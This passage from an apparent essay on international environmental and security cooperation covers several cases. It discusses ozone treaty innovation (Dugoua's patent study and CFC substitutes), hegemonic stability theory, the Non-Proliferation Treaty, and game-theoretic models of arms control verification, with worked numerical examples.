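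But chemists can know about a compound for decades before anybody can sell it as a refrigerant. The first patents on chemicals in this family date from the 1930s, yet only two of the main candidates were in production by 1987. HCFC-22 was too toxic for many purposes, and HCFC-142b would have required different refrigeration equipment. Companies still had to find a cheap way to make the other candidates in bulk, test them for toxicity and adapt their customers' machines. GAO's *Stratospheric Ozone*, a report by the audit office of the US Congress, says the EPA still relied on producers' voluntary cooperation to judge whether likely substitutes were safe. In 1988 the industry did not expect HFC-134a to reach commercial production before 1993. DuPont then announced that it would start by the end of 1990, still ten years after the compound was patented.

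According to Dugoua's summary of Parson's (2003) *Protecting the Ozone Layer*, a history of the international effort, manufacturers stopped researching CFC substitutes around 1981 because they expected the substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs and saw little sign of regulation. Parson also doubts that they had finished products hidden away, because they could prove that a substitute worked only by trying it out with customers.

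Dugoua tested the question with numbers. She listed 14 chemicals that experts had considered the best candidates to replace CFCs, then searched 2.6 million American patents and 1.8 million scientific articles for their names. Research might have been growing everywhere, so she compared them with 28 industrial pollutants that had no connection to ozone and whose patent counts had followed a similar trend before 1987. This method, difference-in-differences, estimates the effect as

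$$(S_{\text{after}} - S_{\text{before}}) - (C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}})$$

where *S* is the average yearly count for a CFC substitute and *C* is the average for a comparison chemical. She also ran a second test, in which she treated the 14 substitutes as one and compared them with a weighted mix of other chemicals, chosen to match their record up to 1985.

| | Patents, 1988–1992 | Articles, 1988–1995 |
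|---|---|---|
| **Yearly average per substitute before the treaty** | 5.4 | 2.2 |
| **Estimated yearly increase per substitute** | 21 | 13 |
| **Increase, substitutes counted separately** | almost 400% | 576% |
| **Increase, substitutes treated as one** | 135% | 177% |

The second test avoids counting a patent more than once when it names several of the chemicals, which may partly explain its lower figures. The increase is large in both tests. Patents on HFC-134a alone rose from about one a year to about 30.

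Dugoua found that monthly patents rose gradually, with no spike, and that the increase became statistically clear in 1989. If companies had been hiding finished work, patents should have spiked as soon as the treaty made that work valuable. Patents also rose sharply for nearly all the substitutes that had no use in consumer products, so public pressure on brands is unlikely to be the main cause. Of the 566 firms that patented after 1987, 87 per cent had not patented on these chemicals before, although the more experienced firms filed 57 per cent of the patents.

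This is good evidence that most of the development work came after 1987, and that companies had not finished it before the treaty, but it is weaker evidence that the treaty caused it. As Dugoua says, her estimate includes the effects of everything that followed the signing, including the stricter amendments and the national laws that put them into effect. It also includes the effects of the scientific findings of 1988. The United States had strong reasons to restrict CFCs by itself, and DuPont restarted its research a year before the treaty, so American regulation alone would probably have led to some of these patents.

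The finding also qualifies Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's argument that new replacements had made giving up CFCs cheaper for the United States and West Germany. It is more accurate to say that in 1987 companies expected it to become cheaper. The industry had by then conceded that it could develop substitutes within about five years if there was a market for them.

Dugoua also argues that a modest but binding treaty can make a stricter one possible, because companies innovate to meet the first target and so lower the cost of the next. The ten-state example partly supports this. Each state that cuts bears a cost of 6.5 and gives every state a benefit of 3, and three states sign. If innovation lowers the cost to 2.5, every state will cut in its own interest. But if the cost falls only to 5, two states are enough to make cutting worthwhile, so the stable treaty shrinks to two members and total welfare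 drops from 70.5 to 50. In this very simple model, cheaper technology can lower total welfare until it is cheap enough for states to adopt alone. Real treaties have other ways to keep members, such as Montreal's trade ban, so this problem may matter less in practice.

### Four uses under one treaty

Companies used the controlled chemicals for very different purposes, and the same treaty had very different results among them. Falkner takes this as evidence against the view that the treaty simply forced technological change.

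CFCs were easier to replace in aerosols than in other uses. Pump sprays and roll-on deodorants needed no new chemistry, and American companies had replaced CFCs in spray cans by the end of the 1970s. European companies at first hoped to use HCFC-22, but after a few brands advertised "ozone friendly" cans, the whole industry switched to hydrocarbons such as butane. Converting the factories cost more, but the propellant was cheaper. By the end of the 1980s most European countries were on course for a 90 per cent cut in aerosol CFCs, which encouraged governments to consider stricter limits in London.

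Electronics manufacturers cleaned circuit boards with CFC-113 and at first insisted that nothing else would work. The chemical companies agreed that it would be harder to replace than CFC-11 or CFC-12. In 1988 the telephone company AT&T and a partner, Petroferm, announced that a cleaner made from natural products could replace it. Other firms redesigned the process so that boards needed no cleaning. World consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992. The users found these alternatives without waiting for their suppliers, who lost a profitable market.

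Makers of refrigerators and air conditioners did wait. Their use of ozone-depleting chemicals rose from about 420,000 tonnes in 1985 to over 480,000 in 1990. They had a technical problem, since a refrigerant has to suit the machine that uses it, but Falkner also blames their close ties to the chemical companies, which wanted to sell them HCFCs and HFCs. In 1992 the campaign group Greenpeace persuaded a nearly bankrupt East German manufacturer to build ten refrigerators that used hydrocarbons. Within a few years, hydrocarbon models had 90 per cent of the German household refrigerator market. They failed in North America, where safety rules effectively kept them out and manufacturers had already chosen HFC-134a.

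Methyl bromide was harder to replace than any of these. Farmers use it to kill pests in the soil before planting, and exporters use it to fumigate crops and wood packaging. No single replacement suits every crop, soil and pest, and growers who gave up methyl bromide got no new product to sell. The parties brought it under the treaty in 1992, and industrialised countries later agreed to phase it out by 2005. But the phase-out does not cover quarantine or pre-shipment treatment, and the parties can exempt "critical" uses for which growers have no technically and economically feasible alternative. American strawberry and tomato growers relied on such exemptions for years after 2005. The exemptions slowed the phase-out, but they probably also made it easier for farming countries to accept it.

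### When the substitute causes another harm

The chemical companies looked for replacements that closely resembled CFCs, so that customers could keep most of their equipment. They settled on two families, HCFCs and HFCs. HCFCs contain chlorine and still destroy ozone, though much less than CFCs do. HFCs contain no chlorine and don't damage the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases.

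People knew of both problems early. Scientists warned in 1988 that HCFC-22 might soon become unacceptable. According to Falkner, industry and government officials largely ignored such warnings because they wanted replacements quickly. But each year of delay meant another year of CFC emissions.

Once companies had invested in substitutes, governments' positions began to follow. DuPont and the French producer Atochem expanded HCFC production while they developed HFCs, whereas the British company ICI moved faster into HFCs. The United States had pressed hardest for cuts in CFCs, but in the early 1990s it wanted a later end to HCFCs than most European governments did.

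HFCs were later restricted too. According to JD Supra, a legal news service, the EPA had long listed them as safe substitutes, and many manufacturers adopted them on that basis. In 2015 the agency prohibited some of them because of their effect on the climate, and in 2016 the parties to the Montreal Protocol adopted the Kigali Amendment. A federal appeals court rejected the EPA's use of existing law in 2017, but Congress gave the agency explicit power over HFCs in 2020, and Courthouse News reports that manufacturers supported the change. A trade association for makers of cooling equipment had joined 35 other industry and environmental organisations in asking the EPA to phase HFCs down.

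Some companies again had a replacement to sell. DuPont had spun off its refrigerant business in 2015 as Chemours, which invested hundreds of millions of dollars in chemicals called HFOs. The Intercept (2018) found records of a 2017 meeting at which Chemours executives sought the EPA's help in promoting HFOs and holding off more environmentally friendly options. A producer with a new product has a reason to support a ban on the old one, but no reason to prefer the safest replacement. The parties to the ozone treaty could correct its mistakes because they kept meeting and could add chemicals to the list, although they took almost 30 years to add HFCs.

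### Fossil fuels and breakthrough technologies

Maxwell and Briscoe warned in 1997 that climate change would not offer the same favourable conditions, because the costs of preventing it would fall heavily on particular industries while the benefits would be spread across everyone. Coal and oil companies sell little else, whereas DuPont earned 98 per cent of its revenue from products other than CFCs. Fuel is also a large part of the cost of electricity, steel or a flight, so users cannot absorb a higher price as easily as refrigerator makers could. Solar panels, batteries and electric cars have become much cheaper since then, and their makers now have a commercial reason to support limits on emissions. But these are mostly different companies from the ones that sell oil and coal, while DuPont sold both CFCs and their substitutes and could make up in one market what it lost in the other.

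Barrett (2009) accepted that existing technology could cut emissions significantly, but thought that stabilising the concentration of greenhouse gases would take a technological revolution. Barrett (2006), in *Climate Treaties and "Breakthrough" Technologies*, concluded that treaties that pay for research would not, in general, work better than treaties that limit emissions. Hoel and de Zeeuw (2009), in *Can a focus on breakthrough technologies improve the performance of international environmental agreements?*, set out his reasoning. States may well fund the research together, since each can see that the breakthrough depends on its share. But if adopting the new technology still costs a state more than it gains, each state again has an incentive to leave adoption to others. In the ten-state example, a clean technology that costs 6.5 to adopt and gives every state 3 will attract three adopters,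 just as any other way of cutting emissions at that price would.

Barrett made an exception for technologies that become more valuable as more states use them. Economists call this a network externality. Suppose that each additional adopter saves every other adopter 1, perhaps through shared charging points and cheaper parts. With *m* other states already using the technology, a state's gain from adopting it is

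$$3 - 6.5 + m = m - 3.5$$

With three other adopters, a state would still lose 0.5 by adopting, but with four it would gain 0.5, and with nine it would gain 5.5. The technology has a tipping point, as the Montreal trade ban did, but no member has to punish anyone. Barrett later wrote that research aimed at such technologies can "transform the problem of deterring free riding". Such technologies still require trust. Narita and Wagner point out in *Expectation-Driven Climate Treaties with Breakthrough Technologies* that the network effect also makes states less certain about what others will adopt. For some technologies, the outcome in their model depends entirely on what countries expect of one another.

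Hoel and de Zeeuw challenge the general conclusion by changing one assumption. Barrett treats the cost of adoption as fixed once the technology exists, whereas they let more research lower it. Suppose that research costing 60 in total would lower the cost of adoption from 6.5 to 2.5. If each of the ten states pays 6, all of them will adopt the technology for their own benefit, and each will end up with 30 − 2.5 − 6 = 21.5. A state that withheld its 6 would prevent the breakthrough and lose far more than it saved. The research might still never begin, because no state will pay if it expects the others not to. Hoel and de Zeeuw show that in this situation a treaty can attract many members and improve on what states would do separately. If the research cost more than 275, however, no state would find it worth paying a tenth of the cost, and in their model the stable treaty would again achieve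 very little.

The disagreement is therefore about whether research can make clean technology cheap enough for states to adopt without a treaty. Research did this for CFCs, at least in rich countries. For fossil fuels, the answer probably differs between uses, which is one argument for dividing the problem up. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) proposed separate but linked agreements for individual gases, eight years before the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to limit HFCs.

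In slides for a later paper, *Getting to Zero*, Barrett (2022) extended the idea to industries, with worldwide technology and fuel standards for each sector. He cites estimates that the European Union's permit system cut emissions by only 3.8 per cent between 2008 and 2016, and that British Columbia's carbon tax cut them by 4 per cent in manufacturing. Such standards could use network effects where they exist, and a sector with few producers would be easier to bargain with. But carbon dioxide comes from nearly every industry, so negotiators would have to find workable substitutes, and companies willing to sell them, for many different sectors.

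## Leadership by a dominant state

Someone has to propose a treaty, work out its terms and win over reluctant governments. According to hegemonic stability theory, this job usually falls to a dominant state, or hegemon, that is strong enough to provide or enforce cooperation largely by itself. Political scientists developed the theory in the 1970s to explain why world trade and finance ran fairly smoothly when Britain, and later the United States, dominated the world economy, but broke down between the two world wars.

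*Hegemonic stability theory* (Webb and Krasner, 1989) traces the idea to the economist Charles Kindleberger and the political scientists Robert Gilpin and Stephen Krasner. Kindleberger treated a stable world economy as a public good, which small and medium-sized countries leave others to maintain. A dominant state can largely maintain it alone by keeping its market open in a recession, supplying a currency that others trust and lending in a crisis. In the 1930s Britain was no longer able to do this, and the United States was unwilling to.

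### Paying for others or pressing them

In the ten-state example, each cut costs the state that makes it 6.5 and brings the world 30, or 3 for each of ten equal states. Suppose instead that one state is much larger than the rest and receives 9 of the 30. It will cut regardless of what the others do, because it gains 2.5 by cutting alone, and the other states receive the remaining 21 at no cost to themselves. In this version of the theory, the dominant state cuts because its own share of the benefit exceeds the whole cost, and it would stop if that share fell below 6.5.

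Gilpin and Krasner accepted this reasoning but put more weight on power. Krasner (1976), in *State Power and the Structure of International Trade*, argued that a dominant state favours open trade partly because it can manage without its trading partners more easily than they can manage without it. It can offer them access to its market, withhold aid, or compete ruinously with them in other countries. It can also use force against weak states. Nineteenth-century Britain gave European grain growers a market by abolishing its import duties, but it forced India into the world economy. Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, distinguishes a "benevolent" strand of the theory, in which the leader contributes more than its share, from a "coercive" strand, in which it can make others contribute.

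Gilpin and Krasner also assumed that states care about relative gains, meaning how much they gain compared with a rival. A government may then refuse a deal that would enrich its country if the deal would enrich a dangerous rival more. In Kindleberger's version, each state considers only its own gains.

Krasner compared his argument with six periods of trade history since 1820 and found that it explained three of them. It did not fully explain the years from 1900 to 1913, the period between the wars, or the years after 1960. The interwar period is the hardest to reconcile with the theory. The United States had by far the largest economy and much of the power to lead, but it showed little wish to do so. It raised tariffs in 1922 and again in 1930, which set off a wave of protection elsewhere.

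### Cooperation after dominance

In the mid-1970s all three scholars warned that American decline would make the world economy less open and less stable. The United States' share of the output of the industrialised OECD countries had fallen from 58 per cent in 1953 to 39 per cent in 1975. When Webb and Krasner checked the prediction more than a decade later, they found that trade was still growing faster than output and international bank lending had risen from $122 billion in 1972 to almost $1.5 trillion in 1985. Oil prices and exchange rates had been unstable and some poor countries could not pay their debts, but the system had not collapsed.

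One defence of the theory is that the United States never stopped being dominant. Its share of output settled at about 40 per cent after 1975, so the defence is reasonable, but it would be more convincing if someone had specified beforehand how large a share a dominant state needs.

Keohane (1984) argued instead, in *After Hegemony*, that international regimes are easier to maintain than to create. A dominant state may be crucial to setting up the rules, but once they exist, governments with enough shared interests can maintain them under conditions that would not have produced them. Keohane also thought that states with strong enough shared interests could create regimes without a dominant state, though not easily.

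Snidal went further and used simple models to show that a dominant state's decline can make the outcome both better overall and more fairly distributed. The numbers used above can produce this result. Suppose the dominant state at first gets 9 of the 30 from each cut and a second state gets 3, and later the two are equal and get 6 each. In both cases, the other 18 goes to small states that never cut.

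| | One dominant state | Two equal large states |
|---|---|---|
| **States that cut** | 1 | 2 |
| **Payoff to the first large state** | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| **Payoff to the second large state** | 3 | 5.5 |
| **Payoff to all the small states together** | 18 | 36 |
| **Total welfare** | 23.5 | 47 |

When the first state was dominant, it cut whatever the second did, so the second had no reason to help. When the two states are equal, neither will cut alone, because the cost to it would be 6.5 and the benefit only 6. If both cut, each has a net gain of 5.5, so they have reason to make a deal. The deal is fragile, because each would gain another 0.5 by letting the other cut alone. It holds only if each is ready to stop cutting when the other does, and if they fail to agree, neither cuts.

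### American leadership on ozone

Sunstein sees the American role in the ozone talks as partly that of a dominant state providing a public good. In the mid-1970s the United States accounted for almost half of the world's CFC use, and its 1978 ban cut American production of CFC aerosols by nearly 95 per cent. The ban looks like benevolent leadership, although it cost Americans little. Most European governments adopted only voluntary codes after their industries warned of tens of thousands of lost jobs, and Europe overtook the United States as the main source of CFC emissions. According to the EPA's later forecasts, even the United States could not have protected the ozone layer by itself.

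American policy also wavered. In 1982 members of the American delegation to the international talks indicated that they would not have banned aerosols if they had known in 1977 what they had learned since. A year later the United States began asking other countries to ban them too. As Sunstein points out, foreign bans would have given Americans more protection at almost no extra cost, because they already had a ban of their own. The Europeans refused, and the talks remained deadlocked through 1984. The United States was about as powerful in 1984 as in 1987, so its power cannot explain why the talks succeeded only in the later year.

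On the final round, Sunstein quotes Parson's judgement that the most important factor behind the 50 per cent cut was a group of activist American officials. They took an extreme position and held it for months against growing opposition at home and abroad. But the agreed figure was close to the midpoint between the United States' proposal and the European Community's, so the result looks more like a bargain between two powers of similar weight than terms a dominant state imposed.

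The threat of trade restrictions was the most coercive part of the American case, and the size of the American market made it more serious. But the United States could not carry out this threat alone under the treaty. It accounted for less than half of world consumption, short of the protocol's two-thirds threshold, so the trade ban could not begin until other large consumers had joined.

Oran Young's *Political leadership and regime formation* (1991) distinguishes three kinds of leader. A structural leader uses its power to press others, an entrepreneurial leader uses bargaining skill to find terms that others will accept, and an intellectual leader changes how others understand the problem. The American market gave the United States structural leadership. Its persistent officials were closer to entrepreneurial leaders, as was Mostafa Tolba, the Egyptian scientist who headed UNEP and helped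 to design the protocol. Rowland and Molina provided intellectual leadership by supplying the central idea.

A country can bargain well and contribute ideas without having a large economy. In 2007 the Federated States of Micronesia, a small Pacific island country, joined a campaign to phase out HCFCs faster and recruited Argentina, Brazil, the European Union and the United States. The parties agreed within six months. In 2009 Micronesia and Mauritius were the first to propose bringing HFCs under the treaty. Scientists helped by calculating that the proposal could avoid up to half a degree of warming by the end of the century, a figure that ministers could remember and repeat. But the parties didn't adopt the proposal until 2016, which suggests how much a small country still depends on larger ones.

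Leadership on CFCs also changed hands. By 1990 the European Community was pressing for a timetable to end their use completely, and ICI, the company that had done most to harden the British position, had seen that it could profit from substitutes. A shift in power between Europe and the United States does not explain this change.

### The bargain on nuclear weapons

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, is a harder test because it asks states to give up a weapon that might decide whether they survive. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections of their civilian nuclear industry. According to H-Diplo/ISSF's *Forum, No. 8* (2015), a discussion among scholars of international security, the nuclear-weapon states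 promised in return to move credibly towards disarmament and provide other benefits. The main one was help with peaceful nuclear technology.

The United States had tried to stop the spread of nuclear weapons before the Non-Proliferation Treaty existed, with mixed results. Roger Smith's *Explaining the non-proliferation regime* (1987) recounts its efforts against the French programme. In 1956 and 1965 France tried to buy Canadian uranium without promising to use it peacefully. The United States objected both times, and both sales fell through. In 1965 it also blocked the sale of computers that could have helped the programme. But France had its own uranium and access to more in its former colonies, and it had tested a bomb in 1960. American pressure hindered the nuclear programme of a determined and capable ally but didn't stop it.

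Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argue that non-proliferation became widespread only because the two superpowers worked together. The spread of nuclear weapons had already disrupted relations within their alliances, which gave both a reason to stop it. They colluded, like firms in a cartel, to coerce states that would not comply. Without this cooperation, a state under pressure from one superpower might have turned to the other for help. Coercion took substantial effort, so the superpowers could rely on it only if most states complied voluntarily. The bargain over disarmament and civilian technology kept the number of holdouts small enough to coerce.

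This resembles Snidal's small group more than a single dominant state. The relative gains that worried Gilpin and Krasner were also less of an obstacle than they might have been between two enemies, because keeping nuclear weapons from other countries preserved both superpowers' lead over them and gave neither much advantage over the other.

Alliances made voluntary compliance easier. West Germany and Japan had the industry to build nuclear weapons, but the United States had promised to defend them, so they had less need of their own. Krasner called American military protection an "overwhelming incentive" for the industrialised market economies to accept open trade. It gave the United States similar leverage over their nuclear plans, because the United States could offer protection as an inducement and also threaten to withdraw it.

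The record is better than diplomats expected in the 1960s, when they thought that many more states would build the bomb. More than 30 states have explored the option, and nine have nuclear weapons today. Four of the nine are outside the treaty's recognised five:

- **India, Israel and Pakistan** never joined the treaty, and all three built nuclear weapons.
- **North Korea** joined in 1985, announced in 2003 that it was leaving, and tested its first bomb in 2006.

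France and China did not join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992, long after they had nuclear weapons. South Africa joined in 1991, after dismantling the small arsenal it had built in secret. The treaty therefore did little to stop the states that most wanted the bomb and were ready to accept the burdens of getting it.

It is harder to say how many others it stopped. Some members did not want nuclear weapons, so by Downs and colleagues' argument their compliance proves little. Coe and Vaynman found support for their predictions in data on how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join or broke the rules, which is fairly direct evidence about the superpowers' behaviour. Their further claim that the regime substantially reduced proliferation deserves less confidence, because it is inferred from their theory and contradicts earlier studies.

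The superpowers also enforced nonproliferation selectively. In a discussion published by H-Diplo/ISSF, the historian Jayita Sarkar asks why the Chinese and Indian nuclear tests made American officials fear that more states would build nuclear weapons in response, when the British and French tests and Israel's nuclear capability had alarmed them less. One possible answer is that a dominant state enforces a rule most strictly when a violation would hurt its own interests.

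Smith concluded that neither power nor self-interest could fully explain the non-proliferation regime, and that analysts should pay more attention to what governments had learned. Coe and Vaynman's account weakens his case because it explains the regime by the interests of two dominant states, whereas the theory he criticised relied on only one. But their account is also consistent with a role for learning, since the superpowers came to fear proliferation by seeing what it did to their alliances.

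### When the strongest state stays out

The Kyoto Protocol and the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines both came into force without the dominant state, the United States. Neither case shows that leadership is unnecessary, because Kyoto achieved little and the countries that joined the landmine treaty were mostly giving up a weapon they could do without.

The Kigali Amendment on HFCs is a more encouraging case. The United States ratified it only in September 2022, more than three years after it came into force, with the votes of more than 20 Republican senators. By January 2026, 172 states had ratified it. But American officials had supported the amendment during the negotiations, and it built on a treaty that already had a fund, a trade ban and nearly 30 years of practice. This fits Keohane's point that established regimes need less help than new ones.

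The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. Its first withdrawal took effect in November 2020, and it rejoined in February 2021. It gave notice again on 27 January 2025, and this withdrawal took effect exactly a year later. The parties set their own targets, so the American exit did not release the others from their promises. In December 2025, while the withdrawal was pending, European Union negotiators agreed on a binding target to cut emissions by 90 per cent from 1990 levels by 2040, though the EU can meet part of it with foreign carbon credits. China still builds the most renewable power, largely because it has become cheap.

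It is too early to tell how the second US exit from the Paris Agreement has affected emissions. The exit probably makes ambitious targets harder to defend in countries that compete with American industry, but nobody can observe the targets those countries would otherwise have set. The case is also a weaker test of leadership than it seems, because an agreement without penalties is little weakened when its strongest member leaves and provides few ways to put pressure on that member. The EU's carbon border charge puts more direct pressure on American steelmakers than the Paris Agreement did, and it applies whether or not the United States is a member.

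A strong national interest explains much of what looks like leadership. The United States pushed for limits on CFCs when it expected to gain enormously from them. Five years after the Montreal Protocol, it was the first industrialised country to ratify the UN's climate convention, but only after its negotiators had kept binding emission limits out of the text. It was the dominant economy both times, so its power does not explain why it supported limits in one case and opposed them in the other. Power made its position more influential, and a dominant state that dislikes a treaty can use that influence to weaken it.

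Leadership adds something if it gets other governments to do what they would not otherwise have done. The best evidence of this in the ozone case is that the European Community wanted a freeze in 1987 but accepted a 50 per cent cut. American officials and the scientists who had found the ozone hole both deserve some credit for the difference. But by 1990 European governments wanted a complete phase-out. Europe might therefore have accepted strict limits without American pressure, but a few years later. That delay would have mattered, because these chemicals last a century in the atmosphere.

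## Arms treaties: verification and weapons states can do without

A government that limits its weapons has to consider whether doing so could leave it at a rival's mercy. A few extra years of CFCs would have harmed everyone, but no country faced that danger. Rivals have agreed to limit their weapons anyway. In 1961 the American strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin described arms control as cooperation between potential enemies who share an interest in avoiding a war that neither intends, limiting the damage if one breaks out, and spending less on preparing for it.

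### Gains measured against a rival

In the ten-state example, each state counted only its own gains. Gilpin and Krasner assumed that governments also care about relative gains, and the political scientist Joseph Grieco (1988) put this into a formula. With *V* for what a state gains from a deal, *W* for what its rival gains, and *s* for how much the state dislikes falling behind, the deal is worth

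$$U = V - s(W - V)$$

Suppose a limit on missiles saves state A 3 units and state B 5. If A subtracts *s* for each unit B saves beyond what A saves, it values the deal at 3 − 2*s*. It therefore refuses if *s* is above 1.5, even though it gives up 3 units by refusing. If the deal saves each state 4 units, both accept it whatever *s* is, because neither gains more than the other.

Balanced terms can therefore overcome the problem, but rivals rarely have the same mix of weapons, and each will press for limits that hurt the other more. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) describes three aims that governments have pursued, often together: fewer weapons, a more stable balance and an advantage over the other side. The Nixon administration combined them when it negotiated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited defences against missiles. Perry World House's *Obstacles to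 Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* credits Schelling with identifying the basic tension between the shared benefits of a deal and each side's desire for the best terms.

Cheating also matters more in arms treaties. The illegal production of CFC-11 did a little harm to everyone, whereas a state that secretly keeps weapons gains an advantage over its rival, and the advantage grows with the depth of the agreed cuts. Hiding 100 nuclear warheads would give a state about 6 per cent more than its rival if both had agreed to keep 1,550, but a monopoly if they had agreed to keep none.

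Two states can also end up in an arms race when neither wants to attack. Robert Jervis (1978) analysed this security dilemma, in which the steps a state takes to protect itself make others less safe, so they arm in response. He thought it mildest when defence is easier than attack and when governments can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, because a state can then protect itself without alarming its neighbours. When attack is easier and offensive and defensive weapons look alike, every government has to plan for the worst. The obvious way for a government to reassure a rival is to open its own weapons to inspection.

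### How much a state can afford to reveal

States spent about 2.2 per cent of world output on their militaries in 2016. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states do not save more of this money by agreeing to the settlement that an arms race would eventually produce. They find the usual explanation, that each side fears secret cheating, incomplete because a state can prove its compliance by giving the other side enough access to its territory.

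In their model, state B might arm and state A watches it. A offers B a better share of whatever they are disputing in return for restraint. B can accept and still try to build a weapon in secret, at a cost of *k* per period. The attempt succeeds with probability *λ*, and if it fails A detects it with probability *τ*. Leaving out the discounting of future payoffs, B keeps the deal if

$$[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \ge \lambda G - k$$

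Here *S* is the most that A can offer B for compliance. B loses *S* if A detects its attempt to build the weapon, and also if the attempt succeeds, because a finished weapon becomes known. *G* is how much better off B would be with the weapon than if A had caught and punished B.

If *S* is 1, *G* is 8, *k* is 0.25 and *λ* is 10 per cent, B expects to gain 0.8 − 0.25 = 0.55 from cheating and to lose 0.1 + 0.9*τ*. A therefore needs at least a 50 per cent chance of detecting an attempt. If *G* were 10, A would need about 72 per cent. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. It rises with *G*, which is why a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero.

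A's own spies and satellites may be good enough to detect cheating. If not, B has to admit inspectors or hand over information. Inspectors may also learn where a base is weak, how good B's other weapons are or who guards its leader, which makes it more attractive for A to attack B or outbuild it. The security requirement is that B must not reveal so much that A would rather exploit the information than keep the deal. If A in the example would exploit it once its chance of detecting cheating passed 60 per cent, any level from 50 to 60 per cent satisfies both states. If B's other secrets are so close to the weapon that A would exploit the information above 30 per cent, no level satisfies both.

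In the model, a deal is always possible without this trade-off, however tempting it is to cheat and even if a violation could be decisive. If monitoring immediately revealed any violation and nothing else, A could respond exactly as it would have with no agreement, so it would risk nothing by signing.

That conclusion depends on A responding. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research group sceptical of arms control, argues that the United States is typically reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process, and so keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. According to Gan (2026), *Agreements Have a Clock*, an agreement also lasts only while each country would still have time to answer a secret advance by the other. A battleship takes years to build, which leaves plenty of time, but other weapons may leave too little.

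### Iraq, battleships and missiles

Coe and Vaynman's starkest case is Iraq between the Gulf War of 1991 and the American invasion of 2003. Iraq hid most of its biological weapons programme for years from inspectors, who learned of it only because Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel. The United States therefore had good reason to want intrusive inspections, but it was also trying to help Saddam's opponents overthrow him. The CIA infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters.

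Inspectors most needed to see the sites that Saddam relied on for his own safety. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, and he lived in them. The office that concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. Nearly all the inspections Iraq obstructed were at sites of this kind, and on captured tapes Saddam and his officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, but senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that it had something to hide.

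The tapes are unusually good evidence of what Iraq's leaders feared. Coe and Vaynman also claim that war would have been avoided without the trade-off. This is harder to accept, because a government already trying to overthrow Saddam might have found other reasons to invade.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Spies and newspapers could follow the construction of a battleship, so the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 needed no inspections. Armies and air forces were harder to monitor, because an aircraft factory could switch from airliners to bombers and conscription gave a country a hidden reserve of soldiers. France wanted inspections for any limits on these forces. Britain refused, partly because its stocks of war material were dangerously low and it did not want France to find out how weak its promise of protection was. The naval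 limits held until the mid-1930s, when political changes in Germany and Japan led them to abandon the treaties. Easy verification had made an agreement possible, but it did not stop Japan from leaving when it wanted a bigger fleet.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which eliminated American and Soviet land-based missiles of intermediate range, shows how states can ease the trade-off between verifying compliance and protecting military secrets. Satellites could miss these missiles because their launchers were mobile. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided that they could not accept the proposal either, because Soviet inspectors would have seen too much. In the second round, they proposed inspecting a single missile factory with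 a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones.

Another reason the Soviet side changed its mind was that its political leaders concluded the military had been resisting inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. They decided that the more limited inspections might embarrass the military but would have little effect on the balance of power. How severe the trade-off seems therefore depends partly on who governs. Vaynman develops this idea in a later book. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, she argues that uncertainty after domestic political change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible.

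The three arms races in the article account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, so the theory is important if it is right. The article measures spending and does not count how often states have tried and failed to limit weapons.

### Telling weapons from civilian goods

Many weapons rely on technology that also has civilian uses. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) use two features of such a technology to predict how hard it will be to control. The first is distinguishability, which is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, how people make it, where they deploy it and how quickly they could convert it. States need closer monitoring when distinguishability is low. The second is integration, which is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology.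 Inspectors are more likely to come across unrelated secrets when a technology is highly integrated.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to tell apart** | Few obstacles: long-range missiles since 1970, early satellites | States avoid or restrict inspections: warships, aircraft, armoured vehicles |
| **Military use hard to tell apart** | Agreements need intrusive inspections, which states can tolerate: nuclear technology, chemical weapons | Agreements are very unlikely: cyber weapons, drones, satellites since 1970, modern biotechnology |

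They tested these predictions on 24 military technologies, which gave 29 cases because some technologies changed category over time. One was nuclear technology, which has so few uses that inspectors at a power plant learn little about a country's other forces.

The superpowers failed to agree on a freeze on long-range missiles in 1964, but they agreed on limits in the 1970s in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe reply that American intelligence had already identified the main Soviet launch sites by 1962, and that the difficulty was that the Soviet Union used the same boosters and sites for space flights and missiles. The Soviet Union later put its missiles in underground silos and built larger rockets for space, after which the United States stopped demanding inspections. Satellites improved and missiles became easier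 to distinguish from space rockets within a few years of each other, so the effects are hard to separate, but an American intelligence estimate from 1971 concentrates on the differences between the rockets.

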